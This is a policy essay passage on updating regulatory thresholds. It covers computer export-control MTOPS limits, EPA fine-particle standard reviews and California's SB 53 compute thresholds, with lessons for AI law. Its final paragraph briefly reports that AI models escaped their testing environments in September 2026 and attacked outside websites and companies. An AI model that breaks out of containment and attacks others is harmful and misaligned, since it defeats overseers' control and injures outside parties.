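| December 28, 2001 | 190,000 MTOPS | 11 months | 60 days | March 3, 2002 |
| February 3, 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 49 months | 60 days | April 24, 2006 |

The shorter wait let the fourth increase almost catch up with the third, so the 28,000 level was in force for only 22 days.

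The threshold grew 95-fold from the act to the letter of December 2001, doubling about every seven and a half months. Ordinary computer chips improved much more slowly. Intel's 386, released in 1985, ran at about 6 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) mentions a mass-market chip of 6,100 MTOPS due in the fall of 2000. Speed therefore rose roughly a thousandfold in 15 years, doubling about every 18 months.

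The threshold rose faster than chip speeds partly because officials kept basing it on bigger machines. They set the 28,000 level just above the expected speed of a computer with eight processors, and the 190,000 level to allow a server with 32. Each processor in the second machine was less than twice as fast as in the first, so most of the nearly sevenfold increase came from having four times as many processors.

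### Whether the delay did harm

At the rate chips were improving, an ordinary computer became about 26 percent faster during a 180-day wait and 8 percent faster during a 60-day wait. The 20 months before the threshold first rose mattered more, because chips more than doubled in speed over that time and the act did not prevent the President from reporting sooner.

The waiting period also burdened exporters less than its length suggests, because the statute governed only the level above which they had to give notice. The Commerce Department set the level for requiring a license by regulation, and Clinton usually raised that one immediately. For example, a company selling a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese university needed a license until October 13, 2000. From then until the following February, it had to give ten days' notice and needed a license only if an official objected.

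The notice requirement seems to have put few sales at risk. Reinsch told Congress in April 1997 that companies were exporting about two computers a week that it would cover. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the listed countries, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, which summarized work from 1998. Both findings predate the increases, and the number of affected sales must have grown as ordinary servers got faster. Even so, the evidence suggests that the requirement caused extra paperwork more than serious commercial damage.

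The level for checks after delivery caused a clearer problem, because the original act fixed it at 2,000 MTOPS and gave the President no power to change it. Clinton warned that this would waste enforcement staff's time on unimportant machines. Congress did not tie the checks to the notice level until October 1999. In January 2002 a Commerce official said that about 700 checks were still outstanding, some of them on computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. The outdated level had added to this backlog, though much of it arose because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

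Most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS by 2001, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If Congress had also fixed the notice level at 2,000 and left it there, exporters would have had to notify the government before shipping ordinary office equipment. Delegation prevented this, even with a six-month wait.

### What Congress did with its review time

Congress let every increase take effect, but it used the waiting periods to get independent advice by requiring GAO to assess the President's reasons. Under the 180-day wait, GAO reported on the first increase in November 1999 (GAO, 1999) and on the third in December 2000, each time about two months before the increase took effect. After the wait shrank to 60 days, GAO testified on the fourth increase only five days before it took effect, and it reported on the fifth increase and the new unit after both were in force.

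GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The President's report of August 2000 covered 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to the new level and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made similar criticisms of the increase to 85,000.

The increase to 190,000 had the weakest support. It began with a letter from a computer-industry coalition in August 2001. The President's report then predicted that 32-processor servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called the increase premature. Auditors contacted all ten companies and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server in May. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. Defense officials said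 the level was based on the market and on what the administration thought it could control, not on military uses.

A long waiting period may encourage this kind of mistake. If a new threshold can't take effect for months, officials have to set it to suit the computers of the near future, which manufacturers know the most about. The August 2000 report relied on industry forecasts for the next six months.

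The Defense Department reasonably objected to the statute, telling GAO in 2006 that the military uses of these computers were too numerous and changed too fast for anyone to analyze them all. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) notes that the administration had neither told Congress that it couldn't meet the requirement nor asked for a change. The administration had little reason to do either, because a new level took effect 60 days after a report, even if the report was incomplete.

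Congress could have stopped an increase only by passing a law, and the act contained no fast track for one. Many legislators wanted looser controls anyway. In September 2001 the Senate voted 85–14 for an export bill that would have repealed the threshold, though the bill never became law. The review period gave Congress good information about weaknesses in the justifications for increases, but most members did not want to act on it.

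### Raising a number that had lost its meaning

In 1995, two years before the act, a study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export controls. One reason was clustering, which means linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. The controls applied to individual machines, so a buyer could legally import slower computers and combine them.

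By 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Clinton set the following year. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective. It also called MTOPS an invalid measure even for single machines, because the figure depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines.

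The limit may still have had some effect. Clusters were harder to run than to build, and an October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a single high-performance computer. A government limited to clustering smaller machines therefore had to do more work for less reliable results. This is why GAO could call the controls ineffective in 2000 and still object in 2002 to giving the same countries ready-made alternatives.

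The increases partly hid the problem. The President's reports in 2000 discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters had already passed the proposed limits. GAO thought that including this would have revealed that the controls didn't work. Still, anyone following the subject knew they didn't. Two other expert groups joined GAO in calling for an end to MTOPS in early 2001. Clinton himself said that January that he wanted to end the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the statute required it.

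Raising the threshold probably delayed a solution more than it hid the need for one. Each increase exempted the machines that companies most wanted to sell. The computer-industry association CCIA welcomed the February 2000 increase as "a temporary reprieve". Once its members could export their current products, they had less reason to push for a better measure, and officials could point to a recent update.

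The wording of the delegation also made the unit harder to replace. It let the President set a new "composite theoretical performance level", the name of the MTOPS formula, and Commerce told GAO in 2002 that replacing the unit would take a new statute. But in 2006 President George W. Bush replaced it under the same, unamended provision. The statute still refers to MTOPS. After *Loper Bright*, a court would be less likely to accept such a broad reading, so if Congress wants the unit in a new law to be changeable, the law should expressly delegate that choice.

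The replacement for MTOPS came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector computers, which are special-order supercomputers that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. MTOPS also counted simple operations that cheap multimedia chips did well, which could double a machine's apparent scientific ability.

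A computer's rating in the new unit, the weighted teraflop, is its speed in trillions of high-precision operations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. A vector computer therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion. The weights were rough, but they made the limit stricter for the machines that mattered most to the military. GAO again could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over other levels. Of 29 computers that had needed licenses with extensive conditions since 2002, exporters could now send all but one to countries such as China and Russia without a license.

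Officials converted some old thresholds to the new unit without reconsidering them. A separate control aimed at terrorism still started at 6 MTOPS, the speed of a 386 chip, and officials converted that threshold to 0.00001 weighted teraflops. Another provision's threshold had stayed at 500 MTOPS because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it during earlier updates.

### What carries over to AI

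Like MTOPS, the number of training operations used in today's AI laws is only a proxy for danger. If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the operations, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 may help for a while. But if the number of operations stops predicting danger, changing the threshold will not fix the law.

A developer would not get around an AI training threshold just by clustering computers, because the threshold counts all the operations used to train a model, on however many machines. MTOPS measured the speed of a single machine. A computer at the 190,000-MTOPS limit would take about 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations.

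An export control can block a computer's sale because of its speed alone, whereas an AI law can use the threshold only to decide which models to test. A harmless model that crosses the threshold therefore costs its developer some money to test and then passes. But a dangerous model that falls below the threshold would not be tested.

Every change to the export threshold loosened the control, so the stricter rule stayed in force during the waiting period. An AI threshold may need to be lowered, and the same waiting period would then leave dangerous models uncovered for longer. Congress could require a waiting period only for increases and let reductions take effect immediately.

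An AI agency might not be able to update its rules this quickly. The last MTOPS increase took about seven months from the industry's letter to the new level, partly because rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt from notice and comment. The government applied export controls to AI models themselves in 2026, and it could try to claim the same exemption for such controls. But a rule on domestic testing would normally need notice and comment unless Congress waived it.

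A 60-day wait for increases would probably be too short for a useful audit, since GAO spent about six months examining the rise to 190,000 MTOPS. Congress should also ask for an assessment of the unit itself. The 1997 act never required the President to report whether MTOPS still distinguished dangerous computers from ordinary ones. If it had, Congress would have received an official answer with the first increase, in 1999.

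## Air-quality standards: rules the law orders to be reviewed

Unlike the export law, the Clean Air Act requires regular reviews. Every five years, the EPA must review its limits on common air pollutants against the latest science and revise them where appropriate. This is the best-developed American example of adaptive rulemaking. The reviews have changed both what the EPA measures and how much pollution it allows, but they have usually been late.

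### Who decides what

Congress wrote the goal into the statute in 1970. Each limit must be "requisite to protect the public health" and leave "an adequate margin of safety". The EPA first summarizes the science on a pollutant's effects in a document called the *criteria*, then bases the limit on it. It does this for six pollutants, including ozone, lead and airborne particles. The states then have to get their air below the limits.

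Congress added the five-year review in 1977. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, called it an "action-forcing device" in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The EPA may revise a limit sooner.

An outside panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, reviews the science and recommends changes. The EPA Administrator can reject its advice but must publish the reasons. The Administrator also appoints the panel's seven members, which limits its independence. The Biden administration dismissed the whole panel in 2021 and reappointed two members, and the Trump administration dismissed the whole panel in January 2025.

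When the EPA sets a limit, it may not consider the cost of compliance or whether every area can meet the limit. States can weigh costs when they decide which polluters must cut back, and the EPA can consider feasibility when it enforces the limit. Congress thus settled the most contentious question, whether to weigh cost against health, and left the agency to judge the science.

### Why the Supreme Court upheld the delegation

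In 1997 the EPA tightened its ozone limit and set its first limits on fine particles. Both pollutants may do some harm at any concentration above zero, so no limit above zero is certain to be safe. Industry groups sued, and in 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had no principle for choosing one limit over another and invited the agency to develop such a principle.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), with no justice dissenting. Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, much as Justice Kagan later read "sufficient" in the telecommunications case. The Court held that this limit was enough for an intelligible principle and that Congress did not also have to specify how much harm was too much.

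Scalia also rejected the lower court's invitation. If a statute delegates too much power, an agency can't fix the problem by promising to use only part of it, because choosing which part to use would itself be a legislative choice. An AI law therefore must contain its own criterion for choosing tests or thresholds.

The Clean Air Act's criterion restricts what the EPA may consider more than it determines the result. In 2024 every member of the scientific panel wanted a lower limit on fine particles, but their recommendations ranged from 8 to 11 micrograms per cubic meter. The EPA chose 9, and the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the evidence could have supported a different choice.

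### Fine particles from 1971 to 2026

The EPA's first particle standard, in 1971, covered airborne soot and dust of all sizes. Research later linked most of the harm to smaller particles, so the agency switched to regulating those under 10 micrometers across. In 1997, it added limits for those under 2.5 micrometers. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, question whether the EPA would have redefined the problem so readily without scheduled reviews.

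| Decision | Annual limit on fine particles, in micrograms per cubic meter | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | First limit for particles this small |
| 2006 | 15, unchanged | The panel had recommended 13 to 14, and a court sent the decision back in 2009 |
| 2012 | 12 | States and health groups had sued over the delay |
| 2020 | 12, unchanged | The panel could not agree |
| 2024 | 9 | The EPA revised the limit early, and the panel unanimously favored lowering it |

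The first three gaps were nine, six and eight years. The fourth was shorter because President Biden's EPA reconsidered the 2020 decision before the next scheduled review. It announced the reconsideration in June 2021, published a supplement on recent studies in May 2022, and issued the new limit in February 2024. Even this shortened process took two years and eight months. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would double about nine times in that period.

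The two most recent decisions reached different results partly because the EPA used different methods. In 2020 the Administrator averaged the pollution levels in the main U.S. studies, got 13.5, and kept the limit of 12 because it was already lower. His successor took the lowest average level in any of the key studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below it. New evidence mattered too, since the 9.3 came from a study published after the earlier review. But depending on how cautious the official was, the EPA could have set a lower limit in 2020 or stopped at 10 in 2024.

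Industry groups and a coalition of states sued in March 2024. They argued that the EPA may revise a limit early only after the same "thorough review" it must carry out every five years. In February 2025, under President Trump, the agency asked the court to pause the case and later said it would write a replacement rule. That November it instead asked the court to strike down its own limit. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, explains that a ruling striking down the limit would have let the EPA get rid of the rule without notice and comment.

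On June 26, 2026, the court refused. The word "thorough" appears in the sentence of the statute that requires five-year reviews but not in the next sentence, which allows earlier changes. The judges thought that requiring a full review every time would stop the EPA from responding promptly to new science. They followed *Loper Bright* by interpreting the statute themselves and gave no special weight to the agency's new reading. But Congress had expressly left the limit to the Administrator's "judgment", so they deferred to the EPA's choice of 9.

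A future EPA can use the same shortcut to loosen a limit if it can support the change with evidence. A lawyer at the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the ruling helps the current administration, which had wanted to reconsider the rule. Twenty-five states and several business groups asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* listed it as ongoing on September 23.

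### From a new limit to cleaner air

After the EPA sets a new limit, states have a year to propose which areas violate it, and the EPA has another year to make the final list. States then write plans for reducing pollution in those areas.

The EPA missed its deadline for the list in February 2026. Its press secretary said the Administrator could take another year if he needed more information, according to E&E News' *EPA to delay enforcement of life-saving air pollution rule*. Health and environmental groups sued in April. In July a federal judge ordered the EPA to finish by February 6, 2027, three years after the agency announced the new soot limit. Air in 73 counties exceeded that limit as of June, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*. The EPA had estimated that compliance would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032.

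Compliance with the previous limit is also incomplete. The Los Angeles area had until December 31, 2025, to meet the limit set in 2012. In June 2026, the agency published a notice on extending that deadline, *Attainment Date Extension for the South Coast* (Federal Register, 2026).

A rule on AI testing would not need most of these stages, because it could bind a few developers directly. But if the law gave the agency more decisions to make after changing a threshold, such as naming the companies covered, there would be more chances for delay.

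### Reviews that nobody wants to force

By April 2026, the EPA was behind on reviewing five of the six pollutants, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). The agency last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011, lead in 2016, nitrogen oxides in 2018 and sulfur dioxide in 2019. The ozone review was due in 2025, but the agency had not published a plan for it. The review of fine particles may also be overdue. The D.C. Circuit said that revising a limit early does not excuse the EPA from its next full review, which was due at the end of 2025 under the statute's five-year schedule.

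Anyone can ask a court to enforce these deadlines. Environmental groups used to do so regularly, and court orders led to several earlier reviews. But Jenner & Block found that no lawsuit is pending over any of the five, because the groups fear that the current EPA would weaken the limits. Industry could sue in the hope of getting weaker limits, but it would then have to defend them against the scientific record.

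Enforcing a review deadline therefore depends on somebody who wants the review and can go to court. Congress could make an AI law less dependent on lawsuits by attaching an automatic consequence to a missed review. For example, the compute threshold could fall by a fixed percentage until the agency completed the review. No official would have to exercise judgment, but an agency that wanted a lower threshold might have a reason to miss the deadline.

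### How few programs adapt as planned

McCray and colleagues examined whether American regulators routinely update old rules as knowledge improves. They compiled 32 initiatives from a 1996 survey of agencies' reviews, further examples from lawyers and officials, and government-wide reforms. They counted a program as *planned adaptation* only if it committed in advance to reconsidering its policy and systematically gathered new evidence for the review.

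The five programs that qualified were the air-quality standards, aviation safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, nutrition standards for people, and nutrition standards for animals.

More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier test, either because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they did not involve substantive changes to rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway-safety agency studied its old rules energetically, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

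The paper offers several explanations as conjectures. Companies are less likely to take a rule seriously if they expect it to change. Officials don't want to look weak by reversing themselves, and reviewing old rules uses staff and money they need for new ones. Outside groups gave less support than expected, perhaps because companies prefer a stable bad rule to a changing one, while public-interest groups fear losing to better-funded opponents each time a rule is reopened. The paper notes that in the major programs the push came from outside the agencies.

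The study was a preliminary survey, and its informal search probably missed some programs. Its strict definition also excludes agencies that simply update rules when they notice a problem. But the finding about broken promises is hard to dismiss, because successive Presidents had ordered agencies to review their rules since 1978, and almost none of those efforts produced a public account of the results.

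Reviews need funding as much as a schedule. Before major reviews of the particle standard, Congress gave the EPA more research money than it had requested, and the National Academy of Sciences helped direct a ten-year program at the largest gaps in the evidence. The human nutrition standards lost their core funding in 1995, and reviews that had taken place about every five years became occasional. An AI agency with an annual review would also need money for new tests, or it would have little new evidence to consider.

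Regulators revise aviation safety rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates each crash and recommends changes, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. Congress separated the board from the Transportation Department in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the FAA of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have since adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Reviewing rules after incidents may suit AI better than a fixed cycle alone, since a serious incident can reveal a gap in the tests at any time.

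The evidence since 2010 makes planned adaptation look more fragile. The program that McCray and colleagues considered the most complete is now late in reviewing its standards for most pollutants, and different administrations have reached opposite conclusions from much of the same research. Yet the program also lowered the fine-particle limit twice, and the second reduction has so far survived an administration that tried to remove it. Wiener and Ribeiro suggest in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* that agencies could also use reviews to compare the effects they predicted with what happened, and so make better predictions for their next rules. For AI, that would mean checking whether models that passed a test later caused the harm the test was meant to detect.

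### Faster tools and their limits

When an agency can't wait for a full rulemaking, its fastest binding tool is the interim final rule. It has good cause to issue one only if advance public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and judges interpret this narrowly. In January 2012 the EPA used an interim final rule to let Navistar, a truck-engine maker, keep selling engines that exceeded an emission limit if it paid a penalty. Competitors sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down that June in *Mack Trucks v. EPA*. The court saw no emergency, because Navistar's trouble came from choosing a technology that did not work well enough.

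Sudden physical danger is a much better reason to skip public comment. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. An AI agency could probably justify an immediate test if researchers discovered that released models could help people make a particular biological weapon. It would have more trouble if its only argument was that AI always changes quickly, because it could then use the same argument to skip public comment permanently.

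Agencies often publish an ordinary proposal alongside a direct final rule, so they can continue with the usual process if somebody objects. An AI agency could use direct final rules to correct a formula or change the format of test reports, but it could hardly use them to replace a test that developers found expensive.

*Guidance* is easier still to change. An agency can issue or revise an explanation of how it reads a rule, or how it plans to use its discretion, without asking for comments. But guidance may not impose new duties. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside EPA guidance on monitoring emissions because officials were treating it as binding. An AI agency could safely publish a list of tests it considers adequate if developers remained free to show that another test was as good. If the agency rejected every alternative, a court would probably treat the list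 as a rule.

Agencies can also adopt technical standards written by outside bodies, which lawyers call *incorporation by reference*. A 1996 law generally requires federal agencies to use such standards where practical. But an agency can't adopt future versions automatically, because the Office of the Federal Register, which must approve each incorporation, limits it to a specific edition. To adopt a new edition, the agency has to amend its rule.

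Agencies can fall far behind as a result. Until 2012, the federal rule on hard hats for construction workers referred to an industry standard from 1969. The workplace-safety agency then adopted newer editions by direct final rule, which took effect about three months after publication. Nobody had a strong reason to defend the old standard, but a new edition of an AI testing standard might attract more opposition, especially if it covered more models.

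A voluntary arrangement avoids part of this problem. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of outside standards that medical device makers can use to show that their products meet certain requirements. It can add a new edition of a standard by publishing a notice, without a rulemaking, because companies may prove safety in other ways. An AI law could require testing and treat approved standards as one way to meet that requirement. The agency would then need enough experts to judge developers who chose another way.

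### The case for stability

Business groups object that frequent revision makes investment risky. A company may spend years planning a factory, and then a lower pollution limit may make its permit much harder to get. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026) warns that the 2024 limit could "restrict or even stop investments" in manufacturing and infrastructure. It adds that more than 84 percent of particle emissions now come from sources such as wildfires, construction and road dust, which states can do little to control. The Office of the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues that quick revisions give too much weight to changing political views.

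Scheduled review addresses much of this objection. If companies know when the agency will reconsider a rule and what evidence it will use, they can plan for the change and try to influence it. The Chamber accepts the five-year cycle but objects to off-schedule revisions that skip the full scientific review. Companies have also had time to adjust, since the EPA lowered the annual fine-particle limit only twice in the 27 years after introducing it. By the second reduction, average concentrations had fallen from 13.5 to 7.6 micrograms over two decades, so most of the country already met the new limit.

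But a schedule reassures investors only if the agency keeps to it. Companies have faced late reviews, an early revision and then an attempt to cancel the result within two years. This unpredictability probably made planning harder than regular five-year reviews would have.

Five years is too long to wait between reviews of AI tests, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would require an annual review of its framework rules. Developers also plan large training runs and data centers well in advance, so they have some of the same interest in stability. An agency could announce each year's tests on a fixed date and apply them only to models whose final testing began at least 90 days later. It could make immediate changes only for newly discovered dangers, and would have to explain publicly why each change could not wait for the next review.

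## California, New York and Colorado: three state approaches to updating AI law

While Congress was debating AI safety, several states passed laws, and each had to decide who would keep its law up to date. California's legislature kept responsibility for updates and asked for advice. New York's legislature gave a new state office power to make rules, though less power than it first appears. Colorado passed a law in 2024, spent two years trying to fix it, and then replaced it in about two weeks. Congress could still override all three laws.

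### What California wrote into its statute

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the text published by the California Department of Technology, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. A company that only retrains somebody else's model apparently is not, because the definition depends on how much computing the developer itself has used.

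A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties fall on these companies. A smaller frontier developer must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the model's release date and the languages it supports. A large one must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

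SB 53 avoids much of the updating problem because it specifies no tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Each large developer sets out its own tests and safeguards in a framework, which it must then follow. The developer has to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore adopt a better test for biological-weapons risk without waiting for anyone's approval.

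A company can drop a strict test next week. The public would learn why within a month, but nobody in the state government could stop the change. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, so a law that forces companies to disclose evidence helps legislators write better rules later. Both arguments are reasonable for a first law, but they depend on somebody using the evidence to change it.

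The legislature kept the thresholds that decide which companies have these duties. Only a new statute can change them.

### How the Attorney General lost the power to adjust coverage

California had come close to delegating its thresholds a year earlier. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency and required the agency to update the compute threshold by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect, according to LegiPlex's summary.

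Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered and that any framework for AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The update clause would have partly met his objection by letting the agency lower the threshold to reach smaller models, but the agency could not have removed the $100 million cost test.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that policymakers make sure someone could update the thresholds in an AI law and also replace the metrics they use. The history of MTOPS supports that recommendation, because officials kept raising the export threshold for years after experts had concluded that MTOPS was a poor metric.

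SB 53 at first followed this advice by delegating. The July 2025 draft let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by rulemaking, according to a analysis that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it on September 5. The amended version did not include that power and instead required the Department of Technology to send the legislature a yearly report recommending changes. The committee considered this version on September 11, and the Assembly passed it the next day.

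According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments were meant to "address opposition concerns". The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, which had welcomed looser export limits in 2000, opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weaker final version to lobbying by the technology industry. The same amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. With so many concessions at once, it is hard to tell how much the rulemaking power mattered to the opponents.

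A reasonable objection to that power was that the Attorney General would also have enforced the law, so one official could have decided which companies it covered and then sued them. But Californians elect their Attorney General, who would have been more directly accountable for a bad threshold than most agency heads. The legislature could also have given the power to a different department, or limited it to a range of thresholds.

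California's law does delegate one small power. The Office of Emergency Services may issue regulations recognizing a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then follow the federal standard instead. The office can use this power to avoid duplicate paperwork, but not to cover more companies or demand more from them.

### The report due on January 1, 2027

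The Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, matching a federal definition where that is consistent with the act's purposes;
2. the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
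3. whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it;
4. how simple it is to work out who is covered;
5. whether outsiders can check the answer.

The last three criteria favor the kind of definition California already has. A developer plans its computing budget in advance and knows last year's revenue, but it can't test what a model can do until it has trained it. A capability test might be better at finding dangerous models, and the department may recommend one, according to the committee's analysis. But the criteria favor measures that are easy to apply, and none of them addresses how well a measure predicts harm. The department could take that into account only through its general duty to consider the scientific literature and the purposes of the act.

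A compute threshold doesn't do well on every criterion either. Outsiders can look up a public company's revenue, but they usually have to estimate how many operations it used to train a model.

The department is an odd choice for this job because it mainly approves and oversees the state government's own computer projects. It can draw on outside expertise, since it invited comments through an online form until June 1, 2026. But the companies it might bring under the law know the most about their own training runs.

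California keeps a public register of reports that agencies owe the legislature. As of August 7, 2026, the entry for the report required under *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no filing. The entry gives due dates for every January 1 until 2039.

The Government Operations Agency wrote a separate state report on AI safety under an order from the Governor. That report came out on November 18, 2026, and proposes new duties and powers that go well beyond the three definitions.

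### What two years do to a threshold

Suppose that in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, a developer needed exactly 10^26 operations to train a model with some dangerous ability. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for that ability threefold every year. The threefold rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. After *t* years, the number of operations needed is:

> 10^26 ÷ 3^t

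If the computing needed to train an equally dangerous model falls threefold each year, it drops from the law's threshold of 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year. By January 2028 it is about 1.1 × 10^25, or a ninth of the amount that triggers the law. The estimate depends heavily on the rate. If the computing needed only halved each year, the January 2028 figure would be 2.5 × 10^25, and if it fell fivefold each year, the figure would be 4 × 10^24.

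A company with $2 billion in revenue might train its best model with 2 × 10^25 operations in January 2028. At the threefold rate, that model should easily have the dangerous ability. But if the company has never trained a larger model, it is not a frontier developer under SB 53, so it doesn't need a safety framework or have to report an attack that the model helps someone carry out.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would make this company a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained the same model would have to report incidents and publish the model's release date and languages, but it would not need a framework or a risk assessment. To require those of the start-up, the legislature would also have to lower the revenue test, which would put more work on small companies.

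The statute also gives the department a reason to favor a higher threshold, because under it the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That frontier keeps moving up as companies spend more. The Assembly committee quoted a forecast that the largest training runs would use about 100 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. This implies a tenfold increase every two years from 2026 to 2030. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 in January 2026 would have to rise to 10^27 by January 2028 to remain the same fraction of the largest training runs.

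The department could defend a threshold of 10^27 if it aims to follow the leading models, or 1.1 × 10^25, about a ninetieth of that, if it aims to keep covering a fixed danger. Choosing between them is a policy decision, which is a good argument for leaving it to elected legislators. Legislators seem to have known about the problem when they passed SB 53. One of its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

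### From the report to an amended law

The report does not require the legislature to act. If legislators act on it at once, an ordinary bill would probably follow the timetable below. The dates after January 1, 2027, assume the legislature keeps to its usual calendar.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The department stops taking public comments | June 1, 2026 |
| The report is due | January 1, 2027 |
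| A legislator introduces a bill | By late February 2027 |
| The first house passes it | By early June 2027 |
| The second house passes it | By mid-September 2027 |
| The Governor signs or vetoes it | By mid-October 2027 |
| The new threshold takes effect | January 1, 2028 |

SB 53 moved at this pace. Its author introduced it on January 7, 2025, the Senate passed it on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12, and Newsom signed it on September 29, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models*. It took effect just under a year after its introduction.

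That is quick for a legislature and similar to the median federal rule in Cato's study. But counting the delay before the bill, 19 months separate the end of public comments from the earliest likely date for a new threshold. At the threefold rate, the computing needed for a fixed ability would fall by a factor of 5.7 in that time. Even if the department recommended the right threshold for June 2026 and the legislature enacted it unchanged, it would be nearly six times too high on its first day in force. The department could allow for this by recommending a threshold for 2028 instead, or a formula that lowers the threshold every year.

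If the legislature doesn't act in the 2027 session, the change probably won't come until January 2029. By then a second and third report should have arrived, perhaps with different numbers.

California can legislate faster. GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains that most bills take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they carry an urgency clause or set their own date. An urgency bill takes effect as soon as the Governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of each house. The Governor can also call a special session, although an ordinary law passed there takes effect only on the 91st day after the session ends.

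In September 2026, Newsom raised the possibility of a special session after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on September 18 he ordered two agencies to recommend changes to state law by November 16. Some of the ideas he wanted them to consider, including a way to shut models down in an emergency, had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

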